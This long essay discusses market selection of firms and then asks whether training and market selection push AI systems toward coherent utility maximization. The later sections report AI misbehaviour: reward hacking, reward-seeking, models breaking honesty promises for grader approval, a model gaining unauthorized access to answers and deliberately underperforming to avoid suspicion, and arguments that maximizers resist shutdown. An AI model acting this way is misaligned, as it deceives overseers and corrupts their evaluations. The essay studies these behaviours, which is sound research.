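Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, reached the opposite conclusion about survival. A firm in their model has capital and uncertain earnings, and its manager decides how much to pay out to investors. The firm fails when its capital runs out. Dutta and Radner define profit maximization as maximizing the expected sum of future payouts, with later payouts counting for less.

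They assume that extra capital becomes less useful as the firm grows. Above some level, a dollar is worth more to investors as a payout than as a reserve, so the best plan is to pay out everything above that level. The firm's capital then never exceeds that level, and eventually a long enough run of losses uses it up.

A small example shows the effect. Each year a firm gains one unit of capital with probability 0.6 or loses one with probability 0.4. If a payout next year is worth 95 percent as much as one today, the best plan is to pay out everything above 3 units. A firm that starts with 3 units and follows this plan lasts about 21 years on average, and it is certain to fail eventually. If the same firm never paid anything out, its chance of surviving forever would be

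1 − (0.4/0.6)³ = 19/27, or about 70%

A firm that pays out at a steady rate below its average earnings of 0.2 units a year also has some chance of lasting forever.

Dutta and Radner show that investors may still finance such a cautious firm if some firms have better opportunities than others. Suppose investors can find plans worth $1.10 in expected payouts for every dollar they invest. A firm whose best plan is worth exactly $1.10 must follow that plan to attract money, but a firm whose best plan is worth $1.50 can promise $1.10 and use the difference to build up reserves. Competition for funds would remove this freedom only if others could copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit.

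If some firms in every new group can last forever, they accumulate while the number of profit maximizers levels off, so the maximizers' share of all firms shrinks toward zero. But this can take a long time. If ten maximizers like the one in the example enter each year, about 206 will exist at any time. If one immortal firm also enters each year on average, immortal firms will take about two centuries to outnumber the maximizers, which is longer than most industries have existed.

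The theorem is also about the number of firms, not the wealth of their owners. Investors can put their payouts into new businesses, so a firm that paid out generously can fail without its owners having lost money. Dutta and Radner acknowledge that their model leaves out takeovers, which might discipline managers who hoard capital.

The firms that fail in this model are coherent maximizers. They fail because they maximize payouts, while selection removes firms that run out of capital. Many of the survivors may also maximize something, such as their chance of survival, so the theorem does not show that selection works against maximization in general.

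### Harming rivals and riding on luck

Firms in Dutta and Radner's model do not compete for customers. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, shows that profit maximizers can also lose out if firms are large enough to affect prices. Suppose two firms have no costs and the price equals 12 minus their total output. If each makes 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. Neither can earn more by changing its own output. But if one firm raises its output to 5 units, the price falls to 3, so that firm earns 15 and its rival earns 12. If survival depends on doing better than competitors, as Alchian argued, selection may favour this kind of spite, in which a firm lowers its own profit but lowers its rival's by more.

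Noise can also distort selection. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes a model by Jerker Denrell, Chengwei Liu and Gaël Le Mens in which a firm's results depend on both skill and luck. If luck persists from year to year and is occasionally extreme, the best performers increasingly owe their position to luck, and selection can favour less skilled firms. The paper also cites models in which competition takes a very long time to settle and a weak strategy survives because it became established early.

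### How large a gap competition allows

Whether the filter is strong in practice is a question for data. Economists usually measure a firm's efficiency by its total factor productivity, which is output divided by a weighted combination of inputs:

productivity = output / (capital^a × labour^(1 − a))

where a is the weight on capital. If competition quickly removed inefficient producers, those making similar goods should have similar productivity.

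Plants in the same industry differ widely in productivity. *What Determines Productivity?* (Chad Syverson, 2011) reports that in a typical narrowly defined US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile makes 1.92 times as much as a plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. In *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India* (2009), Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found wider gaps in those countries, with ratios of about five to one. They estimated that if capital and labour were spread across plants as well as they are in the United States, manufacturing productivity would rise by 30 to 50 percent in China and 40 to 60 percent in India.

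Some of the gap comes from measurement error and from inputs that surveys miss, such as the quality of machines. Syverson notes that more productive plants are more likely to survive, so the filter works in the expected direction on average, but it leaves a great deal of variation in place.

A plant's relative productivity also changes during selection. Syverson reports that a plant typically keeps 60 to 80 percent of its productivity advantage from one year to the next. At 70 percent, about half the advantage is gone after two years. Selection that takes a decade to remove a weak plant therefore depends on the plant's average productivity over many years.

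The filter's strength also varies over time. Ryan Decker, John Haltiwanger and colleagues found in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (2020) that employment at US businesses has become less responsive to productivity in recent decades, even though differences in productivity between businesses have grown.

In a crisis, the filter can reverse. *Economic Darwinism During Recessions* (2007) summarizes a study of Japanese firms from 1994 to 1998 by Kiyohiko Nishimura, Takanobu Nakajima and Kozo Kiyota. During the banking crisis of 1996 and 1997, efficient firms closed while inefficient ones survived. This happened mainly among new entrants and contributed substantially to a fall in Japan's overall productivity. One possible reason is that banks kept lending to weak but established customers, making survival depend more on access to credit than on efficiency.

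### Profitable firms and productive firms

Even strong selection for profit would not necessarily favor the most efficient producers. Most surveys record a plant's revenue but not the number of units sold, so a plant that charges high prices looks productive. Suppose two bakeries use the same inputs. One makes 100 loaves and sells them at 1.00 each, while the other makes 90 and sells them at 1.20 because it has no competitor nearby. The first bakery is more efficient, but it takes in 100 while the second takes in 108, so if one of them has to close, it will probably be the first.

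Lucia Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson separated the effects of efficiency and demand in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008). They studied US producers of simple goods such as concrete, bread and ice, for which the census recorded quantities as well as revenue. Plants that were physically more efficient tended to charge lower prices, while plants with high revenue per unit of input tended to charge higher ones. Both efficiency and strong demand helped plants survive, but differences in demand mattered more.

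New plants charged less than established ones, so studies based on revenue had underestimated the new plants' efficiency. Selection therefore raises efficiency in these industries, and entry contributes more than economists had thought. But selection acts on profitability, so it raises efficiency only to the extent that efficiency makes a plant profitable.

### What survival reveals about motives

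A wide spread in productivity does not by itself refute Friedman, because an inefficient firm may be making the largest profit it can with old machines or a poor location. To show that a firm fails to maximize profit, one has to find a profitable change it could have made but did not.

In *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (2007), Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen scored 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany on 18 practices, such as tracking performance and setting targets. Firms with higher scores were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive. Yet many badly managed firms remained in business, especially where competition was weak or where a family had passed control to the eldest son.

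Those firms might have differed in other ways, so Bloom and colleagues ran an experiment with large Indian textile firms, reported in *Does Management Matter?* (2013). They gave randomly chosen plants free advice on management. Productivity in these plants rose by 17 percent in the first year, and within three years the firms that had received advice had opened more plants. The firms seem to have failed to adopt the practices earlier mainly because they lacked information. Competition had not driven them out of business, because the owners of better-managed rivals had little time to run more plants and so could not easily expand.

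These owners may have wanted as much profit as possible without knowing how to get it. Their firms' survival could not have shown whether this was so, because a firm that calculates well, one that copies a good rival and one that is lucky can all earn the same profits. Asking managers would not settle the matter either because, as Alchian observed, an industry can respond to higher wages even if every manager truthfully denies having changed anything.

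The researchers returned to the Indian plants in 2017, about nine years after the experiment began. The plants had dropped around half of the practices they had adopted, often because a manager had left or the owners were short of time, but they were still better managed than the comparison plants. Many practices had spread to other plants within the same firm. Few had spread between firms, although Alchian's argument relies on competitors imitating each other's good methods.

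## The argument that selection will make AI systems coherent maximizers

Friedman argued that competition leaves firms that behave as if they maximized returns, whatever their managers have in mind. Some AI safety researchers make a similar argument about AI systems, with training and the market as the filter. Steve Omohundro proposed an early version in 2007, and Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed it. It has three premises and a conclusion:

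1. An agent whose preferences fit no single utility function will accept some series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards.
2. A system that can lose in this way does worse than one that cannot.
3. Developers and markets keep and copy the systems that do better.
4. Advanced AI systems will therefore come closer and closer to maximizing expected utility.

Premise 1 is known as a coherence argument. Many people who accept the conclusion add that such maximizers would gather resources and resist shutdown, since both help with almost any goal.

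Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* makes the more cautious claim that strong and general optimization should remove the inconsistencies people could predict. A system might keep others that are too subtle for people to find.

### A money pump

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. Suppose the agent starts with an apple and 9 in cash, and would pay more than 1 to swap any of these fruits for the one it prefers. A trader charges 1 per swap.

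| Swap | Agent gives up | Agent receives | Cash left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apple | Quince | 8 |
| 2 | Quince | Pear | 7 |
| 3 | Pear | Apple | 6 |

The agent has its apple back but has 3 less in cash, and it loses the rest in two more rounds. No utility function fits its preferences, for the same reason that none fits the cycle of tea, coffee and juice.

An agent that looks ahead can escape this pump. Suppose it knows that the trader will make these three offers and leave at the first refusal. It would accept the third offer, so accepting the second means ending up with an apple and 3 less cash. It would rather keep the quince, so it refuses the second offer and has paid 1 for a fruit it prefers to the apple. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson therefore looks for pumps that work even on agents who know in advance what offers they will face.

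Cycles are only one kind of incoherence. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over gambles fit expected-utility maximization if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
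- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, when the rest of the gamble is the same.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C if C is unlikely enough, but not if C is likely enough.

Premise 1 needs a money pump for each axiom, but *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) points out that nobody has found one for continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would always take B rather than run any risk of C to get A. It would pay a penny to remove a 10 percent risk of C, and also to remove a 0.01 percent risk. These payments are not a guaranteed loss, even if they look foolish, because each one reduces the risk of C.

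### How coherence could act on a real system

Even a sound argument against incoherence does not by itself change any system. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes three ways it could matter. An agent may revise its own conflicting preferences, the process that produces the agent (deliberate design or selection for success) may favour more coherent versions, or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones.

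AI Impacts lists four conditions for an agent to revise its own conflicting preferences: it has to detect the conflict, face a large enough risk of loss to make it a priority, want to fix it for that reason, and be able to change its preferences. Selection requires none of these. In an example of Yudkowsky's, an agent trades five apples for two oranges on Monday and two oranges for four apples on Tuesday, losing an apple. Training that penalizes the loss can make the two habits consistent even if no part of the agent ever compares them.

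How much incoherence harms a system depends on its environment. *Agency and Coherence* describes a hypothetical population of replicators with random reflexes, some of which turn situation A into B, B into C, and C back into A. In a lifeless environment, these replicators waste effort only when they meet one of these situations by chance. Coherent competitors, once they exist, can create the situations on purpose and take what the effort produces. Most AI models train without such competitors, so the selection pressure toward coherence is weaker for them.

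### What a selection theorem must specify

In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth (2021) proposed a research programme to make arguments like this precise. A selection theorem describes the kind of agent that evolution, training or competition for profit will favour in a broad class of environments. It has to specify the environments, what counts as doing well in them, and which features of the agent follow. Wentworth groups these features under three questions, which coherence arguments answer as follows.

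| Question | Answer in coherence arguments |
|---|---|
| Representation: what are the agent's parts? | A utility function and a probability distribution |
| Interfaces: what goes into and out of them? | Observations update the probabilities, the outcomes of bets receive utilities, and actions come out |
| Embedding: how do the parts relate to the physical system? | Only through behaviour, since the system chooses as if it had these parts |

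Because of the last answer, a coherence argument cannot show that a utility function exists anywhere inside the system. Wentworth considers existing coherence theorems incomplete for this and other reasons. Many of them also show only that some strategies do worse than others, so it takes a further argument to show that a real selection process removes the worse ones.

A recent theorem is more explicit about what the process tests. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, considers an agent that has to bet on how its environment will respond to an action. It bets either that a certain result will follow at most k times in n attempts, or that it will follow more often. Nayebi measures regret as the share of the best possible success rate that the agent misses. If the better bet wins with probability ½ + m, and the agent picks the worse one with probability w, then

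regret = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

Suppose the better bet wins 80 percent of the time, so m is 0.3. A regret of 3 percent then means the agent bets wrongly only 4 percent of the time. If the better bet wins 51 percent of the time, the same regret allows the agent to bet wrongly about 76 percent of the time. Low regret therefore requires an agent to distinguish cases only where the difference matters.

We can also infer what the agent has learned from its bets. If n is 100 and the agent switches from "more often" to "at most k times" when k reaches 70, it is acting as if the result has a probability of about 0.7. Nayebi proves that if the agent's average regret over all such bets is low, its implied probabilities must be close to the true ones, and that they get closer as n grows. When n is 1, an agent can do well without an accurate model.

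This theorem supports the general idea that selection for performance shapes what is inside an agent. But it concerns the agent's knowledge rather than its preferences, because the experimenter gives the agent its goals. Nayebi also stresses that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test.

### Any behaviour fits some utility function

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that the conclusion excludes nothing. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, takes any system at all and defines a utility function over histories h and actions a:

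U(h, a) = 1 if the system would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The system maximizes this function perfectly, even if it is a robot that twitches on the floor. Being an expected-utility maximizer therefore doesn't imply that a system will gather resources or resist shutdown. Shah disputes the inference from intelligence alone to goals, and treats the claim that people are likely to build goal-directed systems as a separate argument.

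Grace replies that coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. Grace adds that the relevant comparison is between an agent's behaviour and its actual preferences, not preferences an observer invents to fit the behaviour. Grace imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 for a membership without usable morning classes, when a better one cost $5. Some utility function ranks this sequence highest. But if the assistant cares about good memberships and saving money, it has a reason to change.

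Grace expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed. An agent that will trade a red ball for ten to fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on a fixed rate of twelve than to start preferring one exact sequence of trades. It will then waste less, as a company would if it stopped rotating between three chief executives with different plans. Grace doesn't know how strong this pressure is, and humans still make inconsistent choices between gambles after hundreds of thousands of years.

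Another way to answer Shah is to let the utility function assign value only to the final state, as *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) does. Suppose a robot can move between any of three rooms at every step, but always stays where it is. If it starts in room 1, it ends there, though it could have reached either of the others. For this to be optimal, room 1 must be worth at least as much as rooms 2 and 3. The same reasoning applies to starting in room 2 or 3, so all three rooms must be worth the same. Always staying put is therefore optimal only if the robot doesn't care which room it ends up in.

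The proof involves no trader who exploits the robot, and it extends to policies that are only nearly optimal. But it assumes that the robot always knows its current state and what each action will do. If the function could also reward earlier steps, staying put would again be optimal for a robot that likes staying put.

The restriction to final states also excludes some ordinary goals. The AI researcher Richard Ngo gives the example of someone who wants to write a book that at least one person will read every year for the next thousand years. One cannot tell from the state of the world at any single moment whether the author has succeeded, because records of earlier years may be missing or false. Someone who pays to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco may have wasted the money or may have enjoyed the trip. One would have to know that the traveller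 cares only about the destination before calling them incoherent.

Selection may supply this missing information. Developers who score a system on completed tasks would give a twitching robot a low score, however well its behaviour fits Shah's function. The argument is then no longer trivial, but its conclusion depends on what developers reward and does not follow from rationality alone.

### What counts as having a goal

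Ngo does not think Grace's reply repairs the argument. In Ngo's view, the argument needs an account of what it means for a real agent to be a coherent maximizer, not a better estimate of how likely agents are to become one. Grace appeals to preferences inside the agent but, when pressed for a definition, describes them as tendencies to bring about certain outcomes. This defines preferences by behaviour, so Shah's objection applies again.

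Ngo worries that utility functions are no help in understanding how an AI system represents and pursues goals. He compares expected utility to the health points of computer game characters, who die when their points run out. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they suffer enough damage, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about how livers work.

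A defender of coherence arguments answered that a crude measure of health could still help doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo accepted this for triage but not for designing livers. The distinction seems right. A utility function can help predict a system's choices even if nothing inside the system resembles it, as long as it also predicts choices other than those used to construct it. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* similarly argues that a system's behaviour will tend to look goal-directed where modelling it as a utility maximizer is worthwhile.

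Grace and Shah ended up agreeing on more than their titles suggest. They agreed that an agent that already cares about something, however weakly or inconsistently, may face pressure to pursue it more consistently. They also agreed that the argument does not show why an intelligent system must care about anything. Shah thought it plausible that many systems would, but that this would depend on how people built them.

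### What the theorems state

*There are no coherence theorems* (Elliott Thornley, 2023) examines the theorems that AI safety researchers cite for premise 1 and finds that none of them establishes it.

| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem | Preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy the four axioms | Any link between breaking an axiom and losing something |
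| Dutch book arguments | Someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | Any constraint on preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids being worse than another in some circumstances and better in none only if it maximizes expected utility | A reason for completeness and transitivity, which the theorem assumes |

Money-pump arguments do connect the axioms to losses, but they need assumptions about how agents behave, and Thornley doubts one of the assumptions used to argue for completeness. A person might prefer neither a Fabergé egg nor a lost wedding album to the other, even if somebody adds a dollar to the egg. This person has incomplete preferences, like the pizza eaters who would not swap mushroom and anchovy in either direction. Thornley calls this kind of lack of preference a preferential gap.

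Such a person might swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the same egg minus a dollar, but their preferences don't require both swaps. Thornley proposes avoiding the loss by never choosing an option worse than one you turned down earlier. Under this policy, a person who has given up the egg keeps the album, because the egg minus a dollar is worse than the egg.

The policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if the agent knows what offers are coming, plans ahead, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent turned down X and now faces Y and Z. The policy would make it act against its preferences only if Y were worse than X and Z were worse than Y. But then Z would also be worse than X, and an agent that planned ahead would not have turned down X. The policy resembles Petersen's rule, which compares whole plans. Thornley adds that the gap also affects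 the arguments for the other three axioms, because Gustafsson's money pumps for them assume that preferences are complete.

Thornley's policy makes the agent refuse the last swap, which answers some critics' claim that a trader can always get an agent to swap options when it has no preference between them. A better objection, which also applies to Petersen's rule, is that the agent now acts much as if its preferences were complete. However, its refusal depends on its history. If the same agent had started with the album and never turned down the full egg, it could still have accepted the reduced egg.

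Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model a system's behaviour rather than describe how it decides. Even so, Thornley seems right that premise 1 is not a theorem. Its defenders need evidence that real systems with incomplete preferences lose out, which is harder to assume when a simple rule avoids the losses.

### Coherence in the process around a model

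Some researchers think the argument applies to whole processes rather than to models. Training gives a model many habits, each suited to some context, and these may never merge into one set of goals. But a long task succeeds only if the actions taken along the way work toward the same result. On this view, the whole process that carries out the task must be coherent, and it may include instructions, tools, tests and people as well as a model.

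Suppose a model is writing a program in 20 steps, and at each step it has a 5 percent chance of making an error that defeats the program's purpose. Working alone, it finishes without an error about 36 percent of the time. Now suppose that a test catches every error and the model can try each step up to three times, with independent results. The process succeeds 99.7 percent of the time, although the model is no more consistent than before. Similarly, the colonies resisted decoys better than their isolated workers did.

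If this reading is correct, a system can reliably pursue an objective that the model doesn't have outside the task. Anyone worried about dangerous goals would then have to examine how people assemble and instruct the process, as well as the model. Such systems would not necessarily be safe, since they can pursue harmful objectives just as reliably.

*Contra "Strong Coherence"* supports the part of this view that concerns individual minds. It argues that humans, animals and trained models act on influences that vary with context, not on one fixed utility function. For example, fear, play and friendship helped our ancestors reproduce, yet people value friendship for its own sake. One reader of the post suggested that such influences could stop undermining one another without merging into one utility function. Other readers pointed out that agents with changeable values might still build a maximizer,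 perhaps by wrapping a model in a program that scores possible plans and carries out the best.

People also disagree about whether coherence will stay outside the model. Training on tasks that take weeks may reward models for forming lasting aims, and habits that involve planning might come to control those that do not. Sceptics answer that the training data and the environment determine which habits grow stronger, and that many environments reward narrow obedience to the latest instruction.

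### What the argument needs from the world

The selection argument depends on three empirical premises, whether it concerns models or whole processes.

The argument requires that training include situations in which incoherence lowers a system's score. If developers score Monday's trade and Tuesday's trade separately, and no score depends on both, Yudkowsky's agent can keep losing an apple without penalty. Training records in which contradictory choices rarely lowered a system's score would count against this premise, as would models that remained inconsistent across situations that training never linked.

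Training must also preserve whatever made a system successful, and the improvement must carry over to new cases. An agent that learns to refuse the fruit swaps may have learned only to distrust fruit traders. If it then accepted the same cycle of trades with taxi rides, training would have removed one money pump without making the agent more coherent. Evidence that later training routinely restores old inconsistencies, or that buyers choose systems for reasons unrelated to performance, would also count against the premise. Selection among firms also fails when successful firms don't keep their methods.

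Finally, the argument requires coherence to be worth the time and other resources it takes. A reader of *Agency and Coherence* compared a coherent agent that takes 1 unit of time per step with a careless one that takes 0.99 but makes an error in 1 percent of steps. If a single error loses the race, the careless agent wins more than half the time on tasks of up to 68 steps, because 0.99⁶⁸ is just over one half. But if developers count completed tasks per hour, the careless agent ties on one-step tasks and loses on longer ones. Whether carelessness helps or hurts therefore depends on what the filter selects for. This premise would be in doubt if cheaper, less consistent systems kept beating more consistent ones on long tasks, or if systems became much more capable without becoming more consistent.

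## What experiments on AI training have found

The argument that selection will produce coherent maximizers includes claims about training that researchers can test. Reinforcement learning usually changes a single AI model, rather than copying and discarding whole agents as in Brennan, Lo and Zhao's model. The competing variants are traits, meaning patterns of behaviour or reasoning that the AI model shows in some attempts and not in others.

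Most of the experiments are about reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader will reward instead of doing the task for its own sake. The grader is whatever scores the model's attempts, often a program that runs tests.

### How an update spreads a trait

Suppose a model begins a coding task by writing a test with probability p, and otherwise starts on the program straight away. It passes 60 percent of the time when it writes a test first and 50 percent when it doesn't. After each attempt, the training algorithm slightly changes the model's parameters. Whatever the model just did becomes more likely if the reward was above average, and less likely if it was below. If one parameter, the log-odds of p, controls the choice, the average change per update is

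change in log(p / (1 − p)) = η × p × (1 − p) × (r₁ − r₀)

where η is the size of the update, and r₁ and r₀ are the average rewards with and without the trait. With η = 1, the habit of writing tests needs about 133 updates to grow from 10 percent of attempts to half.

This calculation uses only the reward and the probability of what the model did. It doesn't refer to a goal, and the model can write tests without any idea of reward. A trait can also spread without contributing to success. If the attempts that begin with a test also happen to begin with a greeting, training will make both more common.

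Rare traits spread slowly, because training can reinforce only what the model does. If the habit started in 1 percent of attempts, it would need about 1,080 updates to reach half of them, eight times as many as if it started in 10 percent. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this a rich-get-richer dynamic. Because of it, what a model learned before reinforcement learning strongly influences how it behaves afterward.

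The behavioral selection model extends this reasoning to motives. It predicts that a cognitive pattern will gain influence to the extent that it causes behaviour that gets the pattern reinforced, and that the result also depends on how likely each pattern was at the start. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, quotes the model's definition of a cognitive pattern as a computation inside the AI that influences its actions. For example, a cleaning robot might have a circuit that makes it reach for any trash in view. A pattern's influence is how much the AI's actions would change without it.

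### Different motives with the same score

A model could do well in training because it wants to complete tasks or because it wants high scores. Or it might want future influence and expect developers to modify it if its scores are low. If all three motives produce the same behaviour, the scores are not evidence for one over the others.

A simple calculation shows what decides the outcome. Suppose that 90 percent of a model's attempts come from the task motive, 9 percent from the score motive and 1 percent from the influence motive, and that each round of training changes these shares in proportion to how often each motive passes:

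new share = old share × pass rate / average pass rate

The same rule moved wealth between bettors with fixed beliefs. If attempts from all three motives pass 90 percent of the time, the task, score and influence motives stay at 90, 9 and 1 percent of attempts. If some graders have flaws, and attempts from the score and influence motives exploit them to pass 92 percent of the time, the shares change. After about 105 rounds, the task and score motives each account for 47 percent of attempts, and the influence motive for 5 percent. The score and influence motives have both gained on the task motive, but the ratio between their shares is still 9 to 1.

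*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known case of training that fits more than one aim. An agent was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game, but it learned to run to the right. Both behaviors earned the same reward as long as the coin was on the right.

Chance can also affect how training turns out. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small language model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order and let the model choose its own reward from 0 to 9 after each answer. All the runs ended somewhat differently. Some models claimed to have feelings, one became a party loyalist, and another rewarded itself for announcing that its draft was complete and well structured.

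Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by doing something its designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives an example of each combination of the two.

| | Reasons about what will score well | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Unintended behaviour** | Writes a program that only passes the tests, having concluded that this will score higher | An agent in a boat-racing game spins in circles because this earns points |
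| **Intended behaviour** | Considers cheating on the tests but expects the grader to notice | Solves the task |

Unlike the spinning boat, which had no concept of a grader, the model that refrains from cheating is reward-seeking, even though its program is exactly what the user wanted.

### A toy model of reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* examines when training should favour reasoning about the grader over habits that earn the same reward without it. It classifies each attempt as reward-seeking or not. It calls the skills a model uses in attempts that are not reward-seeking "local", because they belong to one environment, meaning a type of task together with its grader. Four quantities determine which kind of attempt training favours.

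| Quantity | Meaning | When it favours reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Initial frequency | How often the model reasons about the grader before training | When it is high |
| Skill gap | How much more often reward-seeking attempts succeed | When it is large |
| Learnability | How quickly each kind of attempt improves with practice | When reward-seeking attempts improve faster |
| Transfer | How far training in one environment changes behaviour in others | When reward-seeking transfers better than local skills |

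In a single environment, reward-seeking competes with local skills. Local skills improve in proportion to how often the model uses them, which at first is nearly always. Reward-seeking wins if its initial advantage lasts long enough, or if it starts behind but improves quickly enough to overtake local skills. Otherwise, local skills catch up and the pressure towards reward-seeking disappears.

Training in more environments can change which behavior becomes dominant. Suppose a model reasons about the grader in 0.1 percent of attempts, and this raises its success rate by 10 percentage points for the first 500 updates, until local skills catch up. Suppose also that the tendency to reason about the grader transfers fully between environments, while local skills do not transfer. The update rule from the coding example then gives the following final frequencies.

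| Environments trained in parallel | Final frequency of reward-seeking |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% |
| 10 | 0.20% |
| 19 | 1.8% |
| 20 | 10% |
| 21 | 97% |

The change is so sudden because a trait gets reinforced more often as it becomes more common. While p is small, each update reduces 1/p by about the skill gap. Here 1/p starts at 1,000, and each environment can reduce it by 500 × 0.1 = 50, so the trait takes off at about 20 environments. A trait that started half as common would need about twice as many. *Physics of RL* reports the same kind of relation from its own equations, a nearly straight line when the initial frequency and the number of environments are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

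The result depends heavily on transfer. If local skills transferred as well as reward-seeking does, they would catch up 20 times sooner with 20 environments, and variety would make no difference. The simulations in *Physics of RL* relax some of the symmetry by letting environments differ in difficulty and in how similar they are to one another. Reward-seeking still rises with variety, provided it gives an advantage on average and transfers no worse than local skills.

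One reader objected that the model leaves out the effort of reasoning about a grader. If that reasoning works only on top of a local skill, developing the skill further might work better. Suppose a penalty for long answers cuts the score of reward-seeking attempts in the example from 10 points to 6. Reward-seeking then needs 34 environments to reach half of attempts, and it starts to decline once local skills catch up. But the reader noted that effort could also favor reward-seeking, because one strategy that succeeds everywhere may be easier to learn than hundreds of separate skills.

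*Physics of RL* acknowledges other unrealistic assumptions, such as sorting every attempt into one of two kinds. It proposes testing the model on small language models where researchers can measure or even set the skill gap and the transfer between environments.

### Measuring the pressures on a trait

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to actual training. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed the framework and verified it empirically across RL pipelines.

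A hypothetical case shows why it helps to separate the pressures. Suppose a model trains on both coding and conversation, and starts flattering users. Its conversation scores reduce flattery by 1 percentage point per 100 updates, but a habit of pleasing the coding grader carries over and increases it by 3. A developer who saw only the net rise of 2 points might penalize flattery in conversations more heavily and leave its source in place. Puria (2026) argues in *Puria's Shortform* for a related distinction between training that changes a model's actions and training that changes its motives, and warns that the effects on motives are hard to predict.

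Measuring the pressures on reward-seeking could also test the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Another reason to expect this applies when the total amount of training is fixed. If a developer spreads 10,000 updates evenly over 10 environments, a skill that works in only one of them gets 1,000 updates of practice. With 1,000 environments, it gets 10. A strategy that works in every environment, as reward-seeking might, gets practice from all 10,000 updates in both cases.

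The same reasoning applies to any general skill. A reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic also works in many environments and is not reward-seeking. Varied training should therefore favour general strategies, but whether it favours reward-seeking depends on how well reward-seeking competes with other general strategies, such as working out what the user wants.

### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

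Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for reward-seeking in the training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. They used checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from a run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

Some models openly reason about graders. In one case that Højmark and colleagues cite, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. But written reasoning is an unreliable measure of how often models target the grader. In tests designed to elicit reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in 30 to 32 percent of attempts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent.

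The researchers therefore tested whether changing a model's beliefs about its grader would change its behavior. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on invented documents in which the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers measured how far their choices followed the grader's preferences.

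The researchers avoided simply putting the grader's preference in the prompt because models often recognize a conflict presented that way as a test. In one transcript, a model sided with the user because it thought graders would reward this. OpenAI explains that setting the grader against another authority also rules out the simpler possibility that documents about list comprehensions make any model use more list comprehensions. The other authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European regulation.

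Across 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader as training continued, though the strength of the trend varied. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the model's choices changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the trend arose just because later checkpoints were better at absorbing documents.

In another test, the model had explicitly promised to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other set, these preferences were reversed. The table shows the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

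| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts, so sampling error could shift these differences by roughly 7 and 5 points, which is too little to explain the growth between the two checkpoints. The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. In the 9 percent condition, the model kept its promise against the wishes of OpenAI's leadership, so a reward-seeker can be very honest if it believes that its grader rewards honesty.

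Training on reward hacking strengthened the effect. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 86 points in a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests.

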